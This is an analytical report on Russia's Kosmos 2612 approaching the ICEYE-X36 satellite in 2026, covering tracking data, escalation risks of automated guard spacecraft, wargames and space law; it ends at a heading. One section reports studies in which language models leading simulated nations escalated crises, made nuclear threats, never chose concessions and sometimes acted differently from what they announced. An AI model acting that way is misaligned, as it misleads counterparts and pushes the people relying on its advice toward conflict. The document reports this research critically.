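At the end of September, Kosmos 2612 began to move. It climbed, came most of the way back down in the second week of October, and then made several small adjustments. *Российский военный спутник "Космос-2612" догнал аппарат ICEYE-X36, который шпионит для Украины* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that these adjustments brought its altitude, inclination and orbital period close to those of ICEYE-X36. LeoLabs tracked it as it closed a gap of nearly 400 km. The manoeuvres were too precise for the alignment to be chance.

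| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 September | Kosmos 2612 raises its orbit |
| 11–12 October | It lowers its orbit again |
| 13–16 October | Small burns align it with ICEYE-X36 |
| 17 October | The company Vantor photographs both satellites and estimates that they are 1.02 km apart |
| 18 October | Probable closest approach, at about 01:35 GMT; LeoLabs reports that the satellites begin to drift apart |
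| 21 October | The United States publicly accuses Russia |

Iceye said little about the approach. *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (Novelly, 2026) quotes a company statement that its constellation "is designed for continuity and resilience", which suggests that losing one satellite would not stop the service. The US Defense Department declined to give details. Space Scout reported that Kosmos 2612 had moved away by 27 October, while the other four satellites stayed roughly in the same plane as ICEYE-X36. Neither government has said that the approach damaged or jammed ICEYE-X36.

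### How close they came

News reports gave distances from 26 metres to just over a kilometre. Part of the spread comes from timing. Vantor took its picture on 17 October, hours before the probable closest approach, so its figure of 1.02 km doesn't rule out a closer pass later. LeoLabs, which has its own radars, estimated the gap at about a third of a mile (roughly 500 metres). Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* gives only an upper limit of one kilometre.

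The 26-metre figure comes from much weaker data. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36*, an automatically generated web page, calculated both satellites' paths from their latest public orbital elements and searched for the smallest gap. It found a gap of 26 metres at 16:07 GMT on 19 October, more than a day after LeoLabs had seen the satellites begin to separate. According to the page, the elements have "kilometre-scale uncertainty". It also lists passes at 136 and 578 metres. A search for the smallest of many uncertain distances tends to pick a moment when errors make the calculated paths look closer than they were.

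The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) reported the 26-metre distance as a fact. Langbroek was more careful in Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). He estimated that the satellites were between 26 and 470 metres apart at 01:35 GMT on 18 October, and could not narrow the range further. Even that range may be too narrow if he relied only on public orbital elements. America 2.0's *Space War Watch* (2026), which recalculated the gap every two hours, treats anything under about 2 km as too small for public data to resolve.

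The best-supported estimate of the distance is a few hundred metres. No good evidence supports 26 metres, though it can't be ruled out. The difference matters for judging intent because a spacecraft closing at 1 m/s would cover 500 metres in about eight minutes but 26 metres in less than half a minute. Orbital Radar lists the relative speed as 0.00 km/s, but that figure is rounded, so the speed could be anything below 5 m/s.

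### What Russia may have wanted

Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused Russia of manoeuvring "dangerously close to a commercial satellite" and said its behaviour was consistent with weapons operations in orbit (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*). *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* (Eckel) quotes a further American accusation of recklessness. DiNanno's description is weak evidence of a weapons operation, however, because the approach was also consistent with inspection.

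Konstantin Vorontsov, the deputy head of Russia's delegation at the United Nations, dismissed the accusations as "absurd". According to Supercluster, he had told the UN in October 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become a legitimate target for retaliation. That warning is a reason to start with a higher estimate of the probability of attack than for an ordinary inspection. Russian statements also seemed to conflict with one another. Wilkins cites Russian television coverage that presented the approach as a way to counter Western intelligence support for Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with a routine or purely peaceful mission.

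Outside analysts have offered several explanations:

- **Preparation for an attack.** Li (2026), in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, warned on 15 October that Kosmos 2612 was moving into position and that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response.
- **A rehearsal or demonstration.** Space Scout suggests that Russia wanted to show that it could deliver a weapon to a Western satellite.
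- **Interception or jamming.** In her commentary on the spring manoeuvres, Suess thought that this was the likeliest purpose. Russia could use Iceye's radar data itself or deny it to Ukraine.
- **Intimidation.** An expert quoted by Eckel, in *Star Wars*, saw potential hostile intent but added that "cooler heads" took the approach for a signal. Another, in Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, called it a display of military prowess that Ukraine could not answer.

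The satellites separated after a short time, which is some evidence against both an immediate plan to destroy ICEYE-X36 and long-term eavesdropping from close range. A short visit would have been enough for a demonstration, a rehearsal or a set of photographs. Suess had argued that photographs would be of little use because Iceye publishes what its satellites can do, and that intimidation alone would hardly justify using so much fuel. The argument about fuel is weaker if the satellites had nothing more valuable to do. A demonstration now seems the most likely explanation, but a rehearsal for an attack would have looked the same, and the visit may have had more than one purpose.

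The Insider quotes a Russian launch analyst, Georgy Trishkin, who thought an attack was unlikely because it would amount to an attack on Pentagon property. That overstates the status of ICEYE-X36, which is a commercial satellite, though an attack on it could still draw in the United States. Trishkin also considered an accidental collision unlikely because both satellites were under control. But they could still have moved into each other if ICEYE-X36 had dodged just as Kosmos 2612 made a planned correction, as in the earlier examples of double manoeuvres. Suess reports that ICEYE-X36 did not appear to move in response to the spring approaches.

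### The record of uninvited approaches

Satellites had closely approached others without their operators' agreement before the October encounter, which Space Scout called the first known case. Earlier cases occurred in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites stay over the same longitude as the Earth rotates. Luch stayed near Intelsat 901 in 2015. In 2018 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, accused Luch of trying to eavesdrop the year before on Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite. Meduza reports that Luch craft were again pursuing Intelsat and Eutelsat satellites in February 2026.

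A narrower claim, that this may be the first unapproved rendezvous in *low* Earth orbit, holds up better. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* attributes it to an astronomer. Bart Hendrickx, who researches Russia's space programme, told Meduza that he knew of no earlier encounter there at such close range. The Insider mentions a pass in May at 2.5 km between Kosmos 2609 and another Iceye satellite, but gives no relative speed, so the pass could have been a chance crossing.

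Russia had followed an American satellite in low orbit before, though from farther away. In early 2020 General John Raymond, then head of the US Space Force, said that two Russian satellites had come within about 160 km of an American spy satellite. That July one of them, Kosmos 2543, released an object at high speed. The United States and Britain called this a weapons test, while Russia said it was inspecting its own equipment. The disagreement would have been hard to settle from the tracking data, which show that an object left the satellite but not its purpose.

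The United States also makes uninvited approaches. Since 2014 its GSSAP satellites have patrolled near geostationary orbit and inspected other countries' spacecraft. The American public catalogue omits their orbits. In January 2022 one of them, USA 270, moved towards two newly launched Chinese satellites, which then left in opposite directions. One ended up where it could in turn observe the American satellite in good light, and neither side explained its actions.

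China's best-documented close operations have involved its own satellites. In January 2022 Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit. This removed debris, but it also showed that China could seize a satellite that had not been built for docking. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, described five objects manoeuvring around one another in coordination and called it "dogfighting" in space. The Space Force later identified them as three Shiyan-24C and two Shijian-6 satellites, all Chinese, operating in low orbit in 2024.

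The term "dogfight" is misleading because pilots in a dogfight try to outmanoeuvre an opponent, whereas all five satellites belonged to one country and none was resisting. Their movements were consistent with practice for formation flying, inspection, refuelling or combat. Guetlein's underlying concern was more reasonable, because skills rehearsed on a cooperative partner could help against a foreign satellite, though a target that dodges, hides its plans or has spare fuel would be a much harder test.

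In the published record, Russia has most often approached foreign commercial satellites, the United States has inspected rivals' satellites in high orbit, and China has mainly practised on its own satellites. The comparison is skewed because much of the tracking data and most of the accusations come from American companies and officials.

### Detecting a manoeuvre

An observer has to detect a satellite's maneuver before judging its purpose. The usual method is to predict the satellite's path from earlier tracking, compare the prediction with new observations and raise an alert when the difference is too large to be ordinary error.

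Suppose the ordinary error in a satellite's predicted position is one kilometre along its track, and the software raises an alert at three times that. A push of 10 centimetres per second along the direction of travel takes about 2.8 hours to move the satellite three kilometres from its predicted position, and a push of one centimetre per second takes 28 hours. An alert based on public data can therefore come too late to warn of an approaching satellite's last, smallest corrections.

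A lower alert level would catch these sooner but produce more false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of checks on satellites that have not moved exceed three times the ordinary error. Checking 10,000 satellites three times a day would then produce about 80 false alarms daily. Raising the level to five times the ordinary error would cut this to about one every two months, but the 10-centimetre push would go unnoticed for 4.6 hours. Better sensors reduce both the delay and the false alarms, so LeoLabs' radars and SpaceX's star trackers help more here than cleverer analysis of public data.

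Even public data work well for tracking large manoeuvres. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's sources dated the burns of Kosmos 2612 to 30 September and 12, 15 and 16 October. Space Scout dated them to 29 September, 11 October and 13 to 15 October. The two accounts agree to within a day or so on the main changes of orbit, though both may draw on the same American catalogue.

### Inferring intent

Inferences about purpose are much harder to test. The *Starlink Constellation* study labelled movements as collision avoidance if they fell close to a risky conjunction, but nobody can know the rule's error rate unless the operator reveals why its satellites moved. The problem is worse for attacks. According to RUSI's commentary, countries have tested destructive weapons in space only against their own systems. A developer has no real attack by one country's satellite on another's to check an attack detector against.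 The developer can score it on simulated attacks, but these include only the tactics their designers thought of.

The Kosmos 2612 case offers a small test of expert judgement instead, because several analysts committed themselves in public before the outcome was clear.

| Source | Judgement or test | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Langbroek, on the spring approaches | No sign of tracking; probably coincidence | Kosmos 2612 matched the target's orbit in October |
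| RUSI, on the late May manoeuvre | A close approach could follow with little warning; interception or jamming likeliest | The approach followed; its purpose is unconfirmed |
| Li, 15 October | Moving into position for close operations, possibly an attack | Closest approach within three days; no reported damage |
| America 2.0, 17 October | If still alongside on 24 October, it has manoeuvred to stay | LeoLabs saw the satellites drift apart from 18 October |

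McDowell was describing the orbits at the time, and he may have been right. But an operator reassured in spring by the absence of tracking would have been surprised in autumn. Li and LeoLabs recognised the approach while it was under way, after the burns had narrowed the possible destinations. Nobody could confirm its purpose even afterwards. Five judgements about one target are far too few to give an error rate, but they suggest that analysts can forecast a satellite's destination days ahead without knowing why it is going there.

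America 2.0's test is a good model because it specified a date and an observation in advance. But two satellites on closely matched orbits can stay near each other for days without firing their thrusters. A 10-metre difference in height makes them drift about 1.4 km a day relative to each other, so remaining within a few kilometres for a week would not by itself prove that either had manoeuvred to stay close.

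### Where software chooses the manoeuvres

There is no public evidence that Kosmos 2612 acted autonomously, although accounts of hostile satellites often assume autonomy. Its known burns were spread over more than two weeks, often days apart, so people on the ground had plenty of time to plan each one. Onboard software may have controlled the final approach, where corrections have to be quicker, but neither Russia nor the companies that tracked it have said so. Public evidence of autonomy is also missing for Luch, the GSSAP satellites and the Chinese group that Guetlein described. A smooth approach looks much the same from the ground whether a person or a program planned it.

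Most documented autonomy comes from cooperative missions, whose operators have reason to publish it. SpaceX's Dragon capsules dock with the International Space Station autonomously, though people can intervene. In 2007, two American satellites in the Orbital Express mission rendezvoused, transferred fuel and exchanged equipment with varying degrees of autonomy. These systems followed programmed logic and approached partners whose designs their operators knew.

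In April 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft tried to approach an old American military communications satellite autonomously, with no way to receive commands from the ground. Its software misjudged its position and used fuel too quickly, and the spacecraft then hit the target at about 1.5 m/s. Both spacecraft survived, and since both were American, no government had to ask whether the collision was deliberate. Observers with only tracking data would have seen one satellite match another's orbit, close in and hit it.

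The target's software could also change what an approach achieves. Suess suggests that Russia may have hoped to frighten Iceye into moving ICEYE-X36, which would have used fuel and shifted the satellite's coverage of Ukraine. A pursuer could get the same result each time it came near a satellite that dodged automatically whenever its estimated risk crossed a fixed threshold, even if the pursuer never intended to touch it.

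## How a close approach can become a clash

An operator that cannot tell an inspection from an attack has reason to prepare for both. It might post a guard satellite nearby, or let its software react without waiting for a person. Its rivals then have to work out what the guard is for. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, and their response makes the first state less safe in turn. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) draws on Robert Jervis, whose 1976 study described how leaders' misreadings of each other can turn harmless beginnings into spirals of hostility.

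Such a spiral can lead to inadvertent escalation without any accident. A guard spacecraft that deliberately moves closer to protect its operator's satellite can alarm a neighbouring operator as much as a thruster that fires by mistake.

### Two guards and one drifting satellite

Suppose countries A and B each have a satellite in the same low orbit, with a guard craft beside it. Neither guard has orders to attack. A's guard moves towards any foreign craft that comes within 50 km of A's satellite. B's guard treats any approaching craft as a threat and moves towards it.

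B's satellite and its guard make a routine move and stop just inside the 50 km limit. A guard flying about 530 metres higher or lower than its target can close the distance by 5 km per orbit, which takes about 96 minutes.

| Time | Distance between guards | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 50 km | A's guard sets off towards B's satellite |
| 3.2 h | 40 km | B's trackers confirm the approach, and B's guard sets off to meet A's |
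| 6.4 h | 20 km | Both guards are still approaching, as their rules require |
| 9.6 h | 0 km | The guards reach each other |

If B's guard had stayed where it was, A's guard would have needed 16 hours to arrive. B's defensive rule therefore brings the confrontation forward by more than six hours. Each country could also truthfully blame the other. A's account would begin with B's satellite crossing the 50 km limit, and B's would begin with A's guard leaving its post.

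Neither rule gives the guards a way to stop, because A's guard keeps going as long as a foreign craft is inside the limit, and B's keeps going as long as A's is approaching.

A's first step is the easiest to change. If A's guard stayed beside its own satellite, on the side facing the visitor, B's rule would never apply. A would have somewhat less time to block a fast attacker but could still watch the visitor. Changing only B's rule would help less, because A's guard would still arrive next to B's satellite, which is what B fears. If both guards had to stop 10 km apart, they would be in a stand-off after eight hours instead of colliding.

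The two operators could also end it by phone. They have more than six hours to talk after B's guard sets off, provided they know whom to call and someone has the authority to recall the guard. A faster guard would remove most of that time. A push of about 3 m/s would carry it 50 km in one orbit, possibly before its next contact with the ground.

### Why operators delegate the response

Navies faced the problem of short decision times before satellite operators did. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers its final 10 km in about 33 seconds. A person may be "in the loop", choosing each target, or "on the loop", supervising a weapon that chooses its own. When time is short, either arrangement can delay the response until it is too late.

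A fast approach in orbit can also leave less than two minutes, so a satellite operator may want a guard that can act alone. Whether that is wise depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the guard can disable an approaching craft, and that doing so always saves the satellite if the attack is real. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *L* the cost of losing the satellite and *C* the cost of disabling an innocent craft. Acting is worthwhile only if

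*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the invented example used earlier for judging intent, a close approach alone meant a 0.3% chance of attack. At that chance, the guard should act only if disabling an innocent craft would do less than about 1/330 as much harm as losing the satellite. When the visitor released an object towards its target, the chance rose to 47%, and the guard could act even if the two harms were almost equal. But disabling another state's satellite by mistake could start a war. If that mistake would do ten times as much harm as losing the satellite, the guard should wait until it is 91% sure of an attack.

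Delegating the decision to software means choosing these values before anyone knows who the visitor is or what else is happening. A person deciding at the time might know that the visitor's owner had called an hour earlier, or that a solar storm had spoiled the tracking data, and could decide to do nothing. Software won't panic, but it can refrain from acting only in situations its developers prepared it for.

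The risk of escalation depends on which response the operator delegates to software. Letting software move a satellite out of the way can waste fuel or surprise the operator of a nearby satellite, but letting it move a guard craft towards a rival's craft, or disable that craft, can start the clash that the operator wanted to prevent.

One side's choice also puts pressure on the other, because if A's guard reacts within a minute, B can't rely on a committee that needs an hour. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation predicts that machines will have to deter one another as well as people. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that this will lead to "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down before they recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. No one can halt the guards of two rival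 states the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

### Bodyguards for satellites

In October 2026 Astroscale, a Japanese company that develops spacecraft for removing debris, proposed a fleet of spacecraft to guard Western satellites (Pultarova, 2026, *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks*). Alex Godfrey, who leads its defence business, said the company could build one in less than three years (Кадук, 2026, *Российская угроза на орбите*). The proposal followed Kosmos 2612's approach to an Iceye satellite. Astroscale already has experience with close approaches. In 2024 one of its spacecraft closely inspected a spent Japanese rocket stage that could not assist the approach.

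Governments had begun paying for related work before that approach. Astroscale's British subsidiary signed a £15 million contract with the UK Ministry of Defence on 29 September, according to *UK MOD Awards £15 Million Orbital Warfare Project to Astroscale* (Parsonson, 2026). The ministry linked the project, called LEDA, to its understanding of orbital warfare but asked the company to withhold the details. LEDA may not involve bodyguards. Such secrecy is normal in defence contracts, but it leaves Russia to guess whether Britain is buying a defensive or an offensive system.

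A spacecraft's purpose is especially hard to guess when it can do more than one job. The Swiss company PAVE Space plans to test a platform called IBEX as early as February 2028. *European Bodyguard Sats are Closer Thank You Think* (Gorman, 2026) lists the uses the company announced for later missions: reconnaissance, bodyguard work, jamming, and the capture or "neutralization" of a hostile spacecraft. With a 100 kg payload, IBEX would have 780 m/s of delta-v, enough to make about 130 trips of 50 km, each lasting one orbit and ending with a stop, or to change the plane of its orbit by about six degrees. It could also wait in orbit for years and then move quickly. A rival watching from the ground might learn where it was, but not which of these jobs it was there to do.

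*Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a more autonomous plan from Shield Space, a British start-up, in which swarms of up to 100 small satellites would defend other satellites with lasers. The company says 100 would cost less than £100 million, or under £1 million each. At that price an operator could afford to lose a few, but rivals could buy similar swarms.

*Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit* (Johnson, Roberts and Weeden, 2022) suggests that a guard could watch a visitor from close by, giving its operator better information sooner. It could also fly in an orbit tilted relative to the visitor's, so that the visitor would risk a collision if it came too close. A guard in a tilted orbit never has to chase the visitor, so it avoids the first step in the loop between A and B. But it protects by creating a constant risk of collision, and the visitor's avoidance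 software might respond in a way that the guard's operator didn't expect.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that guards could stop a determined attack. Lasers, jamming or decoys might confuse an incoming weapon, but an attacker could send several. They also warn of inadvertent escalation, because the equipment that defends one satellite can attack another and an operator can change a guard's mission after launch. If a visitor stays away, the defender can't tell whether the guard deterred it. The visitor's owner may conclude that the guard is a weapon moving into position.

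The case is therefore strongest for a guard that stays near its own satellite and observes. It would give the operator more evidence in the final minutes, when evidence is most valuable. A guard that can capture or disable a visitor offers more protection if an attack comes, but gives rivals more reason to fear it beforehand.

### Wargames with human players

Most evidence about automated escalation comes from games, because armed forces have not yet fought this way in orbit. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) at the American research organisation RAND, drew on a wargame about a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

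Switching a fleet to automatic might work as a signal because it tells the enemy that nobody will be there to hesitate. It is risky for the same reason, since the commander gives up the chance to hesitate if the enemy misunderstands. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to calm a conflict. In the guard example, a craft that slows down halfway may be offering a way out, but software that measures only whether the craft is still approaching would miss the offer.

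RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can't show how often such escalation would happen, and the players had to imagine how the machines would behave. It does show that informed people could reach this outcome without intending to.

A later game, run by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution, was set in a South China Sea crisis about six years in the future. An American carrier group was supporting the Philippines, and both the United States and China had large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who organised the game, argued that the United States would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules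 anyway, and would at least not add to the confusion.

The loop between the two guards supports his argument, because A can prevent it by changing its own rule. One-sided restraint works less well if the other side would start the approach itself. The conclusion is also the players' judgement, and the game did not measure how many clashes the rules would prevent.

### Language models in simulated crises

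Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their design, in which eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Every model escalated at first, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a simulation.

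*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It adds that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models. Another 2024 experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis in which an automatic weapon misfired. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

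Results have been mixed. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) offered models a choice between negotiating, matching an opponent's move and escalating. The models escalated in only 1 of more than 700 valid decisions. In a civilian scenario about winning a championship, they took the equivalent gamble 85.6% of the time when they were losing. Diplomatic language apparently made them more careful.

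Payne's experiment, published in February 2026, was more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every game included nuclear threats or displays, and both sides made them in 95% of the games.

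GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

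The accidents are the part of Payne's games most relevant to vehicles. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. It told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing actions that were already extreme. Similarly, if a satellite fired its thruster by mistake, its operator would know it was a mistake, but the other operator would see only the maneuver. A small error would matter most when the two sides had already escalated close to the limit.

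A reply in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, suggests that the models escalated because of the objectives they were given. It describes three cases in which the models had no set goals and described their own moves instead of picking from a menu. There were too few runs of each to tell whether the goals, the menu or the model's own tendencies mattered most. Framing can also determine whether a model answers at all. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in that experiment answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

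None of these models controlled a vehicle. They read descriptions, reasoned in words about an opponent's resolve and chose national policies. A Starlink satellite compares a probability with a threshold and calculates a burn. It doesn't assess an opponent's resolve, so the rate at which a model makes nuclear threats can't predict how a satellite will behave. The two guards, however, would run into each other even if each followed a one-line rule and used no language model.

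The simulations are better evidence about what could happen when people ask a model for advice after an encounter. If a government had an hour to decide how to respond to a damaged satellite, an adviser that escalates under deadlines and never recommends a concession could do harm. The simulations also suggest testing whether vehicle software behaves differently as time runs out, whether it ever has the option to back away, and how it responds to the other side's mistakes.

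### Encounters between states

Real incidents involving uncrewed vehicles have been much less automated than the games.

| Date | Incident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A Chinese navy crew takes a US underwater drone from the South China Sea | The United States protests, and China returns the drone five days later |
| June 2019 | Iran shoots down a US Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz | President Trump approves an air strike and then cancels it |
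| March 2023 | A Russian fighter collides with a US MQ-9 over the Black Sea | The US crew brings the drone down in the sea, and the United States protests and keeps flying |
| September 2025 | About 20 Russian drones enter Polish airspace | NATO aircraft shoot some of them down, and NATO strengthens its eastern air defences |
| February 2026 | A US fighter shoots down an Iranian drone flying towards an aircraft carrier | Talks between the two countries go ahead three days later |

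In 2016, a boat from a Chinese ship took an underwater drone that the American survey ship Bowditch was about to collect. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. China later said it had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping. The drone was a slow glider that collected ocean data, with no way to respond, so the two governments had time to settle the matter.

Iran and the United States disagreed about whether the Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 had been in Iranian airspace. Trump said he cancelled the retaliation ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. Leaders on both sides treated uncrewed aircraft differently from crewed ones.

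In 2023, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an uncrewed American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew close to it before one struck its propeller, according to the United States. Russia denied any contact. In a similar collision in 2001, both aircraft had people aboard. A Chinese fighter pilot died after hitting an American EP-3 spy plane, and the damaged plane had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Neither collision led to fighting, but after the one in 2001 the two governments had to negotiate over a death and a detained crew.

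People made the key decisions in all of these cases, so none is an example of two agents escalating against each other. Sailors took the glider, Iranian officers fired the missile, and fighter pilots flew the dangerous passes. Some of the Russian drones over Poland may have followed a programmed route or gone off course because of jamming, but people launched them and other people decided to shoot.

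The record is therefore reassuring about human restraint but nearly useless for predicting what automated guards would do. In 2019 the person deciding whether to retaliate changed his mind at the last moment and held back. If the response had been delegated to an automated system, it might have been over before he heard about the incident.

### Whether uncrewed losses calm or provoke

A government may find it easier to tolerate a loss when nobody has died. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by placing national security professionals in crises that differed only in whether the enemy had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result. The incidents of 2016, 2019 and 2023 fit this pattern, and Trump gave the same reason.

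The opposing argument is that low stakes encourage risk-taking. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, based on a review of past operations, finds that uncrewed systems give governments new ways to escalate deliberately, and that governments may be more willing to use them because no crew is in danger. An attacker can likewise be more willing to strike a target that has no crew. RAND's wargame offers some support, as it suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

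The record supports this argument less strongly. Russian pilots harassed MQ-9s over Syria as well as over the Black Sea, and after the 2023 collision American drones reportedly flew farther from Crimea, which would have rewarded the pilots. Three days after the drones entered Poland, another Russian drone entered Romania. In spring 2025 Yemen's Houthi forces shot down seven MQ-9s in about six weeks, but the United States was bombing them at the time, so they already had a reason to attack. We also can't know how many of these provocations would have happened if the aircraft had carried crews.

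Both arguments can be right, because one is about what happens after an incident and the other is about how many incidents there are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of incidents with crewed craft lead to a serious crisis, but only 1% of those with uncrewed craft do. Uncrewed craft would then be safer unless they attracted more than five times as many incidents. No one has measured the real percentages. The wargame and the known cases give fairly good reason to think that losing an uncrewed craft is less dangerous than losing a crewed one, but they don't show how many more provocations uncrewed craft would attract.

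The comparison between crewed and uncrewed craft fits satellites poorly, because almost all of them are uncrewed. The work a satellite does matters more. The United States could replace an uncrewed ocean glider within weeks and lose little but data, but a government that suddenly lost a satellite that warns of nuclear missile launches might fear that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

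## Rules for close approaches

An operator that finds an uninvited satellite beside its own has little law to rely on. No treaty sets a minimum distance between spacecraft, and the general rules that apply do not define their most important terms.

### What existing treaties require

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests in space. A state that has reason to believe its plans could interfere harmfully with another state's activities must hold consultations before going ahead. A state that fears such interference from another state's plans may request consultations.

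The treaty doesn't define "due regard" or "harmful interference", and most governments have avoided explaining how they interpret the terms. The state planning an approach is also the first to judge whether to expect interference. If it considers its satellite a harmless inspector, it can conclude that it need not consult anyone. *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit* found no example, as of 2022, of a country claiming that a close approach had broken international law.

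Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. It applies in orbit because the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow the Charter there. Ramming or seizing another country's satellite could count as a use of force, but flying beside it is harder to classify.

### When proximity becomes a threat

On 23 May 2025, Russia launched the military satellite Kosmos 2588 into an orbital plane very close to that of USA 338, an American reconnaissance satellite. Langbroek, the astronomer who later studied the approach to ICEYE-X36, counted this as the fourth such case in five years. He thought the first satellite may have been on an inspection mission but the later ones were probably weapons. The tracking company Slingshot Aerospace reported that Kosmos 2588 was believed to be capable of destroying a target by impact, and that Russia's failure to disclose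 its mission strengthened this belief. That silence is weak evidence, because most governments say little about their military satellites.

The Lieber Institute's *Shadows in Orbit* (2025) examines the case under both treaties. Even if Kosmos 2588 carries a projectile, its presence in orbit is not clearly illegal, since the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional ones. The treaty's references to "peaceful purposes" don't make it clearly illegal either, because in practice states accept military satellites as peaceful if they neither use nor threaten force.

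The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The Woomera Manual, a non-binding guide by legal experts, adds that a state makes a threat only if its conduct signals, in context, that it intends to use force unlawfully, and that having a weapon is not enough. The context includes how close its satellite is, when it arrived and how tense relations are.

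These factors give no clear answer for Kosmos 2588, and the case for an unlawful threat is weak on the public evidence. The satellite shares an orbital plane with USA 338 and could reach it with relatively little fuel, but sharing a plane does not mean that the two stay close together. Relations between Russia and the United States are tense, but they have been for so long that tension alone would make almost any Russian military satellite near an American one look like a threat. The Lieber Institute analysis concludes only that the positioning "may be seen as" a display of readiness to use force, and that close manoeuvres without notice would arguably breach Article IX.

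The approach to ICEYE-X36 is a stronger case because a Russian official warned in 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become targets. Russia could reply that the official was describing lawful military targets. The two governments would then be arguing about the law of war as well as the UN Charter.

### What the voluntary standards ask

Companies that repair and refuel satellites have more detailed rules. CONFERS, an industry group, published principles in 2018 calling for operations that are consensual, lawful, responsible and transparent. Under its recommended practices, the servicing craft normally flies a *passively safe* path, which won't lead to a collision if the craft loses contact with the ground. It often flies the approach autonomously but pauses at set points until a person approves the next stage.

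ISO 24330, an international standard published in 2022, covers the same kind of work. Companies that follow it plan safe trajectories, prepare for collision avoidance and coordinate the operation with the client.

The US military has its own rules, the Tenets of Responsible Behavior in Space, which the defence secretary issued in 2021. Under them, US forces should show due regard, limit long-lived debris, avoid harmful interference, keep a safe separation and trajectory, and communicate to make space safer.

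| Instrument | Who follows it | Does it require the target owner's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| CONFERS principles | Servicing companies that choose to | Yes |
| ISO 24330 | Companies that adopt it, or whose customers or licensing authorities require it | Yes, for servicing a client |
| US tenets | The US armed forces, as internal policy | No |

A licence can make voluntary standards compulsory. Japan, for example, has licensing guidelines for spacecraft that service others in orbit. But none of these rules binds the Russian or Chinese armed forces, and the US tenets allow American satellites such as GSSAP to inspect others uninvited if they keep a safe path. A CONFERS company should not carry out uninvited inspections.

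### Advance notice and consent

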